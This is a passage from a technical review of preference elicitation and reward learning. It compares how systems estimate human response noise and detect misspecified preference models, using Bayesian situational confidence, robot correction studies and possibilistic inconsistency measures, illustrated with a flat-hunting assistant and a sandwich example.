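*Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* found that psi-marginal was 1.6 times as precise as the psi method after 120 trials. When a participant responded at random, a variant of the psi method still produced a measurable threshold in 33% of cases after 60 trials and 21% after 120, compared with about 4% and 0.15% for psi-marginal. This is good evidence that allowing for lapses helps a system detect that someone is answering at random. However, 60 trials are far more than most preference surveys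 can include, and random responses are the easiest kind of bad data to describe with a noise parameter.

If the only aim is to learn θ in a few questions, averaging the noise out is the better default. The joint rule has one advantage for detecting a wrong model. It sometimes asks dominated questions, which EIG with fixed noise never selects, but this doesn't guarantee that the system will draw the right conclusion from the answers.

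### How much a wrong noise level matters

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, compared systems that assumed a default β with systems that estimated it. A robot had to learn how much a person valued each of four tile colours in a 10-by-10 grid. The person could demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or stop the robot partway along one.

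The robot learned β separately from the colour values, in a calibration phase. The person gave feedback according to values that the experimenters had specified, so any mistakes were visible. A flat-hunting assistant could do something similar by asking the woman to choose for a friend whose priorities it has described. Ghosal and colleagues mention that a system could instead estimate β while the values are unknown, by averaging over the possible values, but they did not test this.

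In their simulations, overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it. After a mistaken answer, the likelihood of the true values falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person makes no mistakes, the true values remain among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes. This agrees with what Sloman and colleagues found when they lowered β in the gambling simulation. Underestimating β made the robot's estimates of the colour values less accurate, but the routes it chose were about as good.

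A wrong β can do harm both when the robot chooses a query and when it interprets the answer. To separate these effects, Ghosal and colleagues tested all four combinations of the correct and default β at the two steps. The robot chose among the three types of feedback by EIG. In one test, comparisons were very reliable (β = 10) and demonstrations were not (β = 0.1), while the default was 1 for all types. The correct β mattered most for choosing the query in this test, because the robot needed it to recognize how informative comparisons were.

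In another test the default β was 10, and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. The robot mostly asked for demonstrations anyway, so the choice of query made less difference. The harm came mainly from interpreting the answers with a β of 10. In a third case, where comparisons were the most informative type and the default overestimated every β, both the choice of query and the interpretation of the answers mattered.

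The large effects on query choice occur when a system chooses between types of feedback with very different reliability. A system that asks only for comparisons doesn't make that choice. In a study with seven people, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02), which the experimenters had deliberately made difficult, and active learning from demonstrations and comparisons together (p = 0.0001). It did not significantly improve learning from comparisons alone (p = 0.34), because the participants compared routes almost perfectly and there was little noise to model. The small p-values should be treated with some caution because the 35 trials came from only seven people.

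The utility study estimates the noise, σ = 1/β, without a calibration phase by finding the utility function and σ that together make the observed choices most likely. The test, repeated 30 times, used a simulated person with σ = 10 who made between 50 and 5,000 random choices between lotteries. As answers accumulated, the error fell towards zero when σ was estimated but hardly changed when σ was fixed at 1 or 100.

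The scoring accounts for much of this apparently decisive result. The study measures the error in the ratio of utility to σ. The best outcome has a utility of 1, so its true ratio is 0.1. Fixing σ at 1 makes the ratio 1, and fixing σ at 100 makes it 0.01, regardless of how much data is collected. The test therefore does not show that a wrong σ leads to worse recommendations.

The simulated person is also extremely noisy. Two lotteries can differ in utility by at most 1, so with σ = 10 she never has more than a 52.5% chance of choosing the better one. If she answered the same question twice, she would give the same answer about half the time. The paper cites evidence that real people are consistent in 75 to 85% of risky choices.

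Noise matters less if the aim is only to recommend something good, because two estimates with the same θ and different values of β rank all flats in the same order. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) designed a method for this kind of aim, for decisions such as how to allocate scarce housing to homeless people. They assume that response errors lie within a bounded set, rather than assigning them probabilities. The method picks queries that lead to a recommendation with the best guaranteed performance, and they evaluate it by worst-case rank, regret and utility.

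A method of this kind still needs a noise level, which it takes as limits on the errors. If the limits are too tight, they can exclude the person's true preferences. If they are too loose, more possibilities remain and the recommendation becomes more cautious. But a moderately wrong limit does no harm unless it changes which option ranks first, whereas any error in σ counts as estimation error in the utility study.

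So a wrong noise level probably does little harm when people answer one type of question carefully and the result is a single recommendation. It does more harm when the system overestimates β, when it must choose between sources of different reliability, or when it needs accurate probabilities. Detecting a wrong model requires accurate probabilities, because how surprising an answer is depends directly on β.

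### When noise stands in for a missing attribute

When the noise parameter is free, any disagreement between the person and the model can be attributed to carelessness. Take the earlier pair in which one flat is €100 cheaper and ten minutes closer. The woman picks that flat 88% of the time when both flats are on quiet streets, but only 31% when it is on a busy road and the other is on a quiet street. If the two situations are equally common, she picks it 60% of the time overall.

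An assistant whose model leaves out quiet and fixes β at 2 puts the probability of choosing the cheaper, closer flat at 88%. Over 20 such questions, it would expect about 18 choices of that flat and see about 12. Under its model, a result that low has a probability of roughly 1 in 700, which is a clear sign that something is wrong.

An assistant that estimates β can explain the 60% exactly with β = 0.39 and no lapses. If it keeps β at 2 and estimates λ instead, it concludes that she answers at random three quarters of the time. In fact, she is as careful as before. The assistant also misjudges her preferences. If it asks the original trade-off question as well, and again only the farther flat is quiet in half the cases, she picks the closer flat 53% of the time. With β = 0.39, this gives θ = 0.58 instead of 0.7, and these values of β and θ reproduce both percentages exactly.

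Like any assumption of more noise, the new β also makes later unexpected choices less surprising. On the first pair, the surprise falls from 3.1 bits to 1.3. The assistant no longer sees the discrepancy that would have exposed the missing attribute, unless it repeats a question and finds her choices more consistent than the new β predicts.

Ghosal and colleagues tested fitting β on simulated people with systematic biases. Some paid too little attention to later rewards, and others gave too much weight to the most intense moment of a route. For people with both biases, fitting β reduced the robot's regret from 0.37 to 0.11, where 0 is as good as knowing the true values and 1 is no better than moving at random. A robot that knew the exact biases reached 0.05. Fitting β did not help with people who were unrealistically optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next.

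In the most relevant of the short-sighted cases, the person paid almost no attention to anything beyond the next step. The robot did worse than one whose model included this bias, because many different sets of colour values explained her behaviour about equally well. This happened even though the logistic model with a fitted β described her behaviour closely and the fitted β was nearly the same whatever colour values she was given, both of which would normally be reassuring.

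The estimate of λ has a similar weakness. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* notes that errors on the easiest stimuli need not be lapses, since low sensitivity, too narrow a range of stimuli or changing weights can also cause them. It counts as lapses only the errors that remain however easy the task becomes, and attributes even those to exploration. The problem is worse in preference elicitation, because a question is "easy" only according to the attributes in the model. The flat-hunter's choice of a more expensive, more distant flat on a quiet street would count as a lapse, although she meant it. A low β or a high λ therefore shows that the answers are hard to predict from the current hypotheses, possibly because those hypotheses are wrong.

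## Measuring whether any hypothesis explains the feedback

A low β is ambiguous, but β measures how well the best available hypothesis explains what the person did, which the posterior over θ does not. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use β this way and call the estimate situational confidence. A high β for a given θ means that θ explains the person's input, so they take a low β for every θ as a sign that what she wants lies outside the hypothesis space.

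### Predicting where someone will walk

The idea comes from research on avoiding collisions. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues had a small quadcopter share a room with a person on foot. The quadcopter predicts her path by assuming that she is heading for one of a few known places by a fairly direct route, and β sets how direct. But she might be going somewhere else, or stepping around a spill that is missing from the quadcopter's map. If β is fixed at a high value, the quadcopter keeps predicting a straight line while she walks around the spill. If β is part of the posterior, each unexpected step lowers its estimated value, so the predictions spread over more of the room and the quadcopter gives her more space.

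Updating the belief has to be very fast, so Fisac and colleagues used only about ten values of β, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. They also let the belief about β drift back towards uniform between observations. Old steps therefore affect the belief less, and confidence can recover when she starts to walk predictably again.

They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the quadcopter flying through the same space. When the quadcopter's model was complete, estimating β did about as well as fixing it at 0.05 or 10. When people had to walk around a coffee spill that the model left out, estimating β kept the quadcopter farther from them and got it to its destination sooner. When people walked to a place not on the quadcopter's list, all three methods kept it at similar distances from them, but it arrived several seconds earlier with the estimated β.

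The quadcopter could avoid a collision without identifying the spill, because it only had to detect that its predictions had become unreliable. An assistant that has to recommend a flat must also identify what its model is missing.

### A joint belief over preferences and confidence

Bobu and colleagues applied the method to learning what a person wants a robot to do. The robot updates its beliefs about θ and β together, as the flat-hunter's assistant did when its β was uncertain. They add a test of the result. For each θ, the robot finds the most probable β, and if this β is below a threshold ε for every θ, the robot raises a flag. They restrict θ to vectors of length 1, which fixes the scale of the weights so that β can be compared between hypotheses. No single threshold suits every case, so they suggest calibrating ε on a few simulated inputs, some of which the model can explain and some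 of which it can't.

How the robot should respond to a flag depends on the task. If it is carrying something with the person, it can stop and ask what she meant, but if it is working on its own and she only occasionally intervenes, it can ignore the input and carry on. The robot can also average over β instead of using a threshold. It learns less from the input the closer β is to zero, and at β = 0 its belief about θ doesn't change, because every θ gives the input the same probability.

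### Tests with demonstrations

In the first tests, a person guided a seven-jointed robot arm by hand to demonstrate how to move a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. To keep the calculation manageable, Bobu and colleagues used 19 values of θ, nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and 1,500 sampled movements to represent all those the person could have made.

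In one example, a computer-generated demonstration kept the cup as close to the table as possible, and the posterior peaked at the correct θ and the highest β. When a person demonstrated the same preference less perfectly, the correct θ was still the most probable, but the peak was lower and at a lower β. A third demonstration, also computer-generated, was optimal for keeping the cup away from the person's body, but distance from the body is not one of the robot's features. The posterior was then almost uniform over θ and concentrated on the lowest values of β.

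They then collected demonstrations from 12 people.

| What people demonstrated | In the robot's model? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β on the correct θ for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for every θ |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave a high β on "avoid the laptop" |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | One demonstration was ambiguous, but all 12 together identified θ |

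Changing the starting position made the method miss a real gap in the model. From the new position, some movements that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot was confident in the wrong explanation. The flat-hunter's assistant has the same problem if the closer flat is always on a busy road. Since θ = 0.35 with β = 2 exactly reproduces her choices between pairs like the first one, situational confidence stays high and the assistant does not report a gap.

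The table task shows the opposite problem. The robot summed distance from the table over the whole movement, so the ideal demonstration drops the cup to table height immediately and then slides it along. Most people lowered it gradually. The robot had the feature they were demonstrating, but the formula for that feature didn't match their idea of a good movement, so they looked noisy. More generally, Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a wrong hypothesis space from a wrong choice rule.

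Even in the laptop task, β peaked at about 1 for all 12 demonstrations together, compared with 100 for the best single demonstration, because two people had brought the cup too close to the laptop. The robot still identified the correct θ. A threshold that ignores this variation would raise false alarms when people are only a little clumsy.

### Tests with physical corrections

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. There is no time to calculate a full joint posterior, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from wasted effort. Suppose the person applies a push u, which changes the robot's known features by some amount, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount. The estimate is

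β̂ = k / (2c(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and c is the weight that the model puts on effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table, so β̂ is high. If the person pushes mostly sideways and the cup happens to drop a little, most of the effort was unnecessary for that change, so β̂ is low. She was probably trying to change something else.

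The robot uses β̂ to calculate w, the probability that its features explain the push. This requires training data from pushes whose purpose the experimenters knew. The feature weights then change by

θ_new = θ_old − α·w·(change in features)

where α is the step size. If w is 1, this is the standard update, and if w is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

To obtain the training data, the experimenters asked another 12 people to correct the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from themselves. They then calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot's model had included only some of these features. The estimate was significantly higher when the model included the feature that the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.9, p = 0.0017).

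This is a small difference between averages. An F statistic of 9.9 with 521 degrees of freedom implies that whether the feature was present accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β̂, partly because explained pushes varied widely, which inflates the total. Still, applying a yes-or-no threshold to a single push would probably lead to many mistakes, so scaling the update by w is safer.

The final study compared the scaled update with the standard one. Twelve people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task and left it out in another. The experimenters showed participants the desired movement in advance, so everyone taught the same preference.

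When the feature was missing, estimating β led to movements closer to the desired one (p = 0.001), and the robot's weights shifted less (p = 0.0025). When the model included the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the methods. Participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not report that the robot completed the task better or understood them better. This makes sense because the method only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing, so a robot with no feature for the cup's angle still can't learn to hold it upright.

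### Asking the person to teach a new feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) adds a way to repair the model. If β̂ is below the threshold, the robot does not update its weights but asks the person to teach it a new feature through "feature traces". To teach it about the laptop, for example, she starts with the arm directly above the laptop and guides it outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. She does this several times in different directions.

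The method assumes that the feature is strongest at the start of a trace and declines along it, so a trace with 40 positions provides 780 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns a function that reproduces this order. It also learns to give similar values to the starting points of different traces, and similar values to their end points. The robot adds this function to its features with an initial weight of zero, then updates the weights using the push that it couldn't explain earlier.

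The longer version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), reports that four traces were enough for simple features such as distance from the table. A feature that penalised passing over or between two objects needed more. The experimenters then removed one feature at a time from the robot's model and compared the method with a neural network that learned from full demonstrations and had the remaining features and more data points. The preferences learned from feature traces were closer to the true ones at every amount of data they tested.

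Twelve people who were new to the method also taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Their features were much closer in quality to those taught by experts than to untrained functions. When the robot used these features to learn preferences, it again did better than the network, even though the network had learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. All twelve people had a technical background, so the general public may find teaching features harder.

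These results are good evidence that people can teach a missing feature, but they provide little evidence about whether the robot can detect that one is missing. The experimenters assumed that it could and told participants which feature to teach. They did not test whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, as when someone reaches out to correct a robot. The best evidence about detection is still the earlier comparison of β̂ for different pushes.

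Whether the method works outside robotics also depends on what data the system has. The neural network takes as input the positions of the robot's joints and the surrounding objects, so the robot already had the laptop's position and lacked only a feature that used it. If the flat listings include the floor and the distance to the nearest main road, the woman could teach the assistant about quiet by ranking a few flats from quietest to noisiest. But if nothing in the listings is related to noise, the assistant can't learn a function for it, however many flats she ranks.

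### A separate β for each feature

More recent work tries to locate the problem more precisely. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β:

P(movement) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the value of feature i for the movement and θᵢ is the feature's weight. If βᵢ is near zero, the demonstrations provide almost no information about how much feature i matters.

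The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Someone who is paying attention to the distance to the laptop will keep it roughly constant, but if she isn't, the distance will vary a lot. The robot judges whether the variation is high by comparing it with simulated demonstrations in which the feature either did or did not matter. But high variation could also mean that she doesn't care about the feature, and demonstrations can't separate the two explanations because only the product βᵢθᵢ affects their probability. The robot therefore reports which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. These requests improved its estimate of the person's preferences significantly more than random ones did.

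This is more specific than a single β, but it can only find a feature that the person taught badly, not one that is missing from the robot's list of candidate features. Merker and colleagues assume that this list covers everything relevant from the start, and they make the same assumption in their follow-up, where the diagnosis from the demonstrations guides pairwise queries. Neither paper tests whether a low β can reveal a missing attribute from choices alone. The measure of variation would not transfer directly to choices either, because the system picks both options, so how much an attribute varies between them depends mostly on the system's questions.

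### From demonstrations to choices

A choice between two options reveals much less about β than a demonstration does. Suppose a person could have made any of 1,500 movements. If she acted at random (β = 0), the probability of her movement would be 1 in 1,500. With a high β and a θ that explains the movement perfectly, it would be near 1. A single demonstration can therefore favour a high β over β = 0 by a factor of up to 1,500. For a choice between two options, the maximum factor is 2, so at least 11 perfectly explained choices would be needed to provide as much evidence.

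Unexplained choices are also weaker evidence than they might seem. Suppose the best θ predicts each answer with a probability of 0.9, and compare it with β = 0, which predicts 0.5. An answer that goes against the best θ multiplies the odds in favour of β = 0 by 0.5/0.1, or 5. An answer that agrees with it multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. If a share f of the answers is unexplained, the odds tend to rise only if

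f·ln 5 + (1−f)·ln 0.56 > 0

which means that f must be above about 27%. Someone who contradicts the best θ in 20% of her answers does so twice as often as the model expects, yet the evidence for β = 0 gets weaker as she continues. After 20 answers, four of them unexplained, the odds have fallen by a factor of about 19.

Setting β = 0 treats answers as random, which poorly describes someone whose preferences depend on an attribute the model omits. Most of her answers may still agree with the model. A low but positive β fits her better, so the system should consider several values of β.

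| Prediction under the lower β | Lower β as a share of the original | Effect of an unexplained answer on its odds | Effect of an explained answer | Share of unexplained answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | × 5 | × 0.56 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | × 3 | × 0.78 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | × 2 | × 0.89 | 15% |

Intermediate values make the estimate of β more sensitive, but the evidence accumulates slowly. If 30% of the answers are unexplained, it takes about 20 answers on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the β that predicts 0.7. If 20% are unexplained, it takes nearly 70 to reach the same odds for the β that predicts 0.8, which is too many for most preference surveys.

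These figures also hold only if the best θ makes strong predictions. As the posterior narrows, the questions with the highest EIG tend to be near the person's estimated point of indifference, where the best θ might give the likelier answer a probability of only 0.6. An unexplained answer then multiplies the odds in favour of β = 0 by 1.25 instead of 5.

The rule for raising a flag also behaves differently with choices. A single demonstration can lower β for every θ, but a single answer to a trade-off question can't, because some θ always fits it. For example, when the flat-hunter chose the cheaper flat B, θ = 0.1 gave that choice a probability of 96%. β falls for every θ only after several answers that no single θ fits.

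The exception is a question for which every θ makes the same prediction. Suppose she picks the quiet flat over the one that is €100 cheaper and ten minutes closer. If β = 0.5 and β = 2 were equally likely beforehand, her choice raises the probability of β = 0.5 to 76% under every θ. The rule is designed to detect this, but one such answer is not enough to act on, because at β = 2 someone who cared only about rent and commuting would give it 12% of the time.

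For choices, the counterpart of the scaled update is the lapse model with λ = 1 − w. If w is 0.6 rather than 1, her choice of flat B multiplies the odds of θ = 0.3 against θ = 0.7 by 2.3 instead of about 5. A low w would therefore have prevented most of the assistant's mistake about her commute.

The difficulty is in estimating w. When someone pushes a robot, the wasted effort is evidence about w that doesn't depend on knowing θ. Tapping one of two flats involves no wasted effort to measure, so the assistant has to estimate w from the same answers it uses to learn θ. It needs several answers before it can tell whether they are consistent with each other.

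### When the hypothesis space is too flexible

Bobu and colleagues think the biggest limitation is that even when a rich hypothesis space is wrong, some θ in it may explain the input fairly well. The robot then mistakes the misfit for slight noise. Their experiments used only a few features, so they don't show how quickly this problem grows as features are added.

We can calculate this for pairwise choices. Suppose a model gives each of ten attributes a positive or negative weight and adds them up. If the questions involve sufficiently different trade-offs, some set of weights will agree with all of the first ten answers, whatever they are. Even if the person answers by tossing a coin, there is a 50% chance that some set of weights will agree with all of her first 20 answers. The chance falls to about 3% only after 30 answers. A person with one unmodelled attribute is far more consistent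 than a coin, so she could be even harder to detect.

The flag is particularly vulnerable because a single θ with a high β is enough to prevent it. A safer measure is the probability of each β averaged over θ. If only a tiny share of the possible weights fits her answers, a high β gave those answers a low probability in advance, and the average reflects this. Averaging can't help when a wrong θ fits easily, as θ = 0.35 does for the flat-hunter.

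As a remedy, Bobu and colleagues propose collecting more inputs and making them more diverse, since one wrong hypothesis is less likely to explain them all. They leave open how a robot should ask for diverse input. For the flat-hunter, more diverse input would mean adding pairs with both flats on quiet streets, where θ = 0.35 usually predicts the wrong choice.

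## Detecting contradictions with graded sets of preference models

Robust elicitation is an older alternative that assigns no probabilities to answers. The system keeps a set of preference models, each one a possible θ, and discards every model that disagrees with an answer. *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret* (Adam and Destercke, 2021) modifies this approach to measure how badly a person's answers contradict each other.

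### How one answer can exclude the truth

Their running example is a woman choosing a sandwich. Each sandwich has a score out of 10 for flavour and another for price, and cheaper sandwiches score higher on price. The system assumes she adds the two scores, with a weight of w on flavour and 1 − w on price. Her true w is 0.9.

| Sandwich | Flavour | Price | Value for any w | Value at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
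| Cheese | 5 | 9 | 9 − 4w | 5.4 |
| Duck | 10 | 0 | 10w | 9.0 |
| Fish | 8 | 4 | 4 + 4w | 7.6 |
| Ham | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

A robust system recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's maximum regret is the most that any other option could beat it by under a model still in the set. Before the person answers any questions, the system recommends ham, which has a maximum regret of 3. The set never grows, so the maximum regret of the recommendation can't rise. This guarantee holds only if the person never makes a mistake and the initial set contained her true preferences.

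Suppose the system first asks her to choose between fish and duck, and she picks fish by mistake. Fish is the better choice only if w is at most 2/3, so the system discards her true weight, and no later answer can restore it. It now recommends cheese, her least favourite, and calculates a maximum regret of 0.67, but her actual regret would be 3.6. The system then asks her to compare cheese with its strongest alternative, ham. She correctly picks ham, which leaves only weights between 0.5 and 0.67. Ham is the best sandwich at all of these weights, so the system recommends it with a maximum regret of zero, although duck is worth 2 points more to her.

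Her answers never produced a contradiction because the system only asks questions for which the remaining models predict different answers, so any answer she gives fits at least one model. Asking her to choose between ham and duck would have exposed the mistake, but the system didn't ask because all the remaining models predicted ham.

A wrong model family can exclude the truth even if the person makes no mistakes. After the flat-hunter's honest first answer, the Bayesian assistant still gave her true commuting weight some probability. A robust assistant would have discarded that weight and every other weight above 0.5.

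Sometimes the family contains no correct model. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and getting $5 million has a utility of 1, expected utility theory can explain the first choice only if the utility of $1 million is above 0.91, and the second only if it is below 0.91. After the first answer, a robust system would keep only utilities above 0.91. These utilities all predict the same answer to the second question, so the system would not ask it.

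*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) cites such findings as a reason to use cumulative prospect theory instead. Its method also narrows a set of candidate preferences with each query, but the set includes ways of distorting probabilities. This helps only if the broader theory describes the person answering.

### Grading the models

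Adam and Destercke make models less plausible instead of discarding them. Their method uses possibility theory, which gives each model a plausibility between 0 and 1. Plausibilities don't have to add up to 1, so several models can have a plausibility of 1. The person or the analyst gives each answer a certainty α. Models that agree with the answer keep a plausibility of 1, and the others get 1 − α. At α = 1 the others are ruled out, as in ordinary robust elicitation, and at α = 0 the answer has no effect.

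To combine several answers, the system can take the minimum plausibility that they give each model. The inconsistency is then

K = 1 − (highest remaining plausibility)

so K is zero as long as at least one model agrees with every answer.

In the paper's example, the woman picks fish over duck with a certainty of 0.7, then duck over ham with a certainty of 0.9. (The paper's text gives the second answer as ham over duck, but its calculation and figure fit duck over ham.) Duck is better than ham only if w is at least 0.7.

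| Flavour weight w | Fish over duck, α = 0.7 | Duck over ham, α = 0.9 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.67 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.67 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 and above | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

No weight is consistent with both answers. The highest remaining plausibility is 0.3, so K is 0.7. Her true weight of 0.9 is now among the most plausible, because she was more certain of the second answer than of the mistaken one.

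The minimum works less well if every answer has the same α. Once the answers contradict each other, every model disagrees with at least one of them, so every model has a plausibility of 1 − α. The plausibilities then no longer distinguish the models, and K stays at α even if more contradictions follow.

Multiplying the plausibilities avoids this. If the best model disagrees with m answers, then

K = 1 − (1−α)^m

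With α = 0.7, K is 0.7 for one unexplained answer, 0.91 for two and 0.97 for three. K therefore depends on how many answers the best model can't explain, but not on how many questions the person has answered. Two unexplained answers out of 50 give the same K as two out of five. K also doesn't depend on how close each choice was, unless α is lower for close choices.

### Choosing the next question

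To choose a query, the system calculates a graded regret for each option. For each level of plausibility, it finds the option's maximum regret over the models at or above that level, then takes a weighted average of these maxima. It recommends the option with the lowest graded regret and asks the person to compare that option with its strongest alternative. The loop ends when K exceeds a limit, the graded regret falls below a threshold, or the system has used up its questions.

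This rule can expose the mistake that the robust system missed. Suppose again that she mistakenly picks fish over duck, and that every answer has a certainty of 0.7. The graded regret of cheese is 0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.97, because the weights above 0.67 still count for 0.3. Cheese is still the recommendation, but its strongest rival is now duck. She picks duck over cheese, which fits any weight above 0.64, so K is still zero. The system now recommends ham and compares it with duck. Ham scores higher than duck under every fully plausible model, but she picks duck, so K rises to 0.7. The system therefore finds the contradiction on the third question, which the robust system would never have asked.

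K does not identify the wrong answer. If the system multiplies plausibilities, it rates a mistake about fish and duck and a mistake about ham and duck as equally good explanations. K also does not show whether anyone made a mistake. The flat-hunter's first answer fits only commuting weights up to 0.5. If she then had to choose between two quiet flats, one €300 more expensive but 20 minutes closer, she would usually take the closer one, which fits only weights of 0.6 and above. K would again be 0.7, although both answers were honest.

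Like EIG, the rule still misses some of the most revealing questions. It never selects a pair in which one option is better under every model, because the worse option can't be the recommendation or its strongest rival. So the flat-hunter would never see the quiet flat paired with the cheaper, closer one.

The stopping rule also becomes less reliable when answers conflict. Adam and Destercke define regret as zero at any level of plausibility that no model reaches. After a contradiction, these levels make up a share K of the average, so a high K lowers the graded regret. At K = 0.91, the graded regret is at most 9% of the highest maximum regret. A system that checks regret but not K could therefore stop and treat its recommendation as safe when the answers are highly inconsistent.

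### How well K detects errors

Adam and Destercke tested the method on simulated people. In each of 200 simulations, the system had 30 options with four criteria and could ask up to 15 questions. The first detection test used the correct model family, but the simulated person answered at random 30% of the time, so about 15% of the answers were wrong. The system multiplied plausibilities and stopped at the first contradiction, which sometimes appeared as early as the third question.

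The average regret of the final recommendation was 0.105 for ordinary robust elicitation, 0.081 with α = 0.9, and about 0.044 with α = 0.7 or 0.5. These results are good evidence that the graded method limits the damage from random errors, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from stopping early and how much from giving each answer less weight.

In a second test, the system assumed a weighted sum, but some simulated people followed a different family of models, the ordered weighted average. This attaches the weights to an option's worst score, second-worst score and so on, regardless of which criteria those scores belong to. Someone who puts most of the weight on the worst score will avoid any option with a serious weakness. The system was effective at detecting such people, and also people who always answered at random. Detection could take longer when the weights were drawn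 at random, because those people's answers were closer to what a weighted sum would produce.

The simulated people in this test also gave random answers 30% of the time, which would eventually raise K even under the correct model. None of the three groups actually followed a weighted sum. The test therefore doesn't show how much of K came from the wrong model family, or how often the method would raise a false alarm.

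*Handling Inconsistent Preferences using Possibilities and Information Fusion* (Adam and Destercke, 2023) tests another mismatch. The simulated people followed a complex model such as a Choquet integral, in which the effect of one criterion can depend on another, while the system assumed little or no interaction. The system detected an inconsistency in 8% of cases after 5 answers, 30% after 10 and 40% after 15. Adam and Destercke attribute the remaining cases to people whose preferences involved no real interactions, so there was nothing to detect.

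The accompanying poster partly supports this explanation. The relevant figures are unlabelled but appear to show how much worse the recommendation was than the best option. The average was 0.095 when the system detected the wrong model and only 0.009 when it didn't, so the undetected errors mostly did little harm. But an 8% detection rate after five answers is of little use in a short survey.

### Changing the model during the session

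After detecting a contradiction, the system can keep the answers and reinterpret them under another model family. In *Uncertainty in preference modelling*, Destercke proposes a sequence of increasingly flexible families, moving to the next whenever the current one is inconsistent with the answers. The poster by Adam and Destercke compares two kinds of switch.

| Switch | Detected, model kept | Detected, model changed | Not detected |
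|---|---|---|---|
| From no interactions to complex interactions | 0.095 | 0.068 | 0.009 |
| Between two families without interactions | 0.103 | 0.006 | 0.024 |

Switching between equally simple families almost eliminated the loss, but switching to a more complex one helped much less. The authors suggest two reasons. The complex family increases the number of parameters from p − 1 to 2p − 2 for p criteria, and the query rule may not suit it. *Stratégies d’auto détection de modèles erronés en élicitation de données personnalisées* (2025), a research proposal from the French laboratory LIAS, raises the first concern too, warning that the earlier answers provide little information about the best recommendation if the new family is too complex.

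In these tests, the system switched to a family that the experimenters knew was suitable. A real system has no such information, and a fall in K after the switch is only weak evidence that the new family is suitable, because a more flexible family that includes the old one can never fit the answers worse. It can even fit a slip, but it can't supply a missing attribute such as quiet.

If the person made a mistake, the system can instead drop some of the answers. Adam and Destercke tested several ways to choose which answers to keep. Keeping the best possible consistent subset reduced the loss to 0.007, but choosing that subset requires knowing the truth. A practical rule had a loss of 0.046, slightly worse than the 0.037 for the graded method with no repair. So far, they have assumed in advance whether the person or the model is wrong, then applied the matching repair.

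### Does Bayesian updating hide contradictions?

Adam and Destercke argue that a Bayesian system can't detect inconsistency because it rescales its probabilities to add up to 1 after every answer. This is true of the posterior. If the flat-hunter picks the quiet flat over the cheaper, closer one, the posterior doesn't change, because every θ gives that choice the same probability.

But the total that the system divides by is the predictive probability of her answer, which here is 0.12, a surprise of 3.1 bits. A Bayesian system hides the contradiction only if it discards this number.

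Destercke makes a stronger version of the argument. Multiplying two probability distributions gives a total below 1 even when they agree, so a low total doesn't by itself indicate a conflict. K, however, is exactly zero whenever some model fits every answer. The Bayesian system therefore needs a baseline, but its response model already provides one, the entropy of the predicted answer. For the flat-hunter's question, the expected surprise was 0.53 bits and the actual surprise was 3.1 bits. A formal test of such differences must remain valid when the system applies it after every answer.

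A Bayesian system can calculate K itself. Suppose it assumes that each answer is wrong with probability ε, whatever the options. A model that disagrees with m of n answers gives them a likelihood of ε^m·(1−ε)^(n−m). Dividing by (1−ε)^n, the highest possible likelihood, gives (ε/(1−ε))^m. This equals the plausibility under the product rule if 1 − α = ε/(1−ε), so α = 0.7 corresponds to an error rate of 23%.

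Unlike K, the predictive probabilities also show how strong the evidence is. In the sandwich session that reached K = 0.7, the woman picked fish over duck, duck over cheese and duck over ham. A Bayesian system that starts with every flavour weight equally likely and assumes a 15% error rate would give these answers probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.34 in turn. The total surprise is 4.4 bits, compared with 3 bits for someone tossing a coin, so the answers are only 2.6 times as likely under coin-tossing as under the model. This is weak evidence against the model, as it should be, because a person with a 15% error rate has a 39% chance of making at least one mistake in three answers.

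## Random test questions

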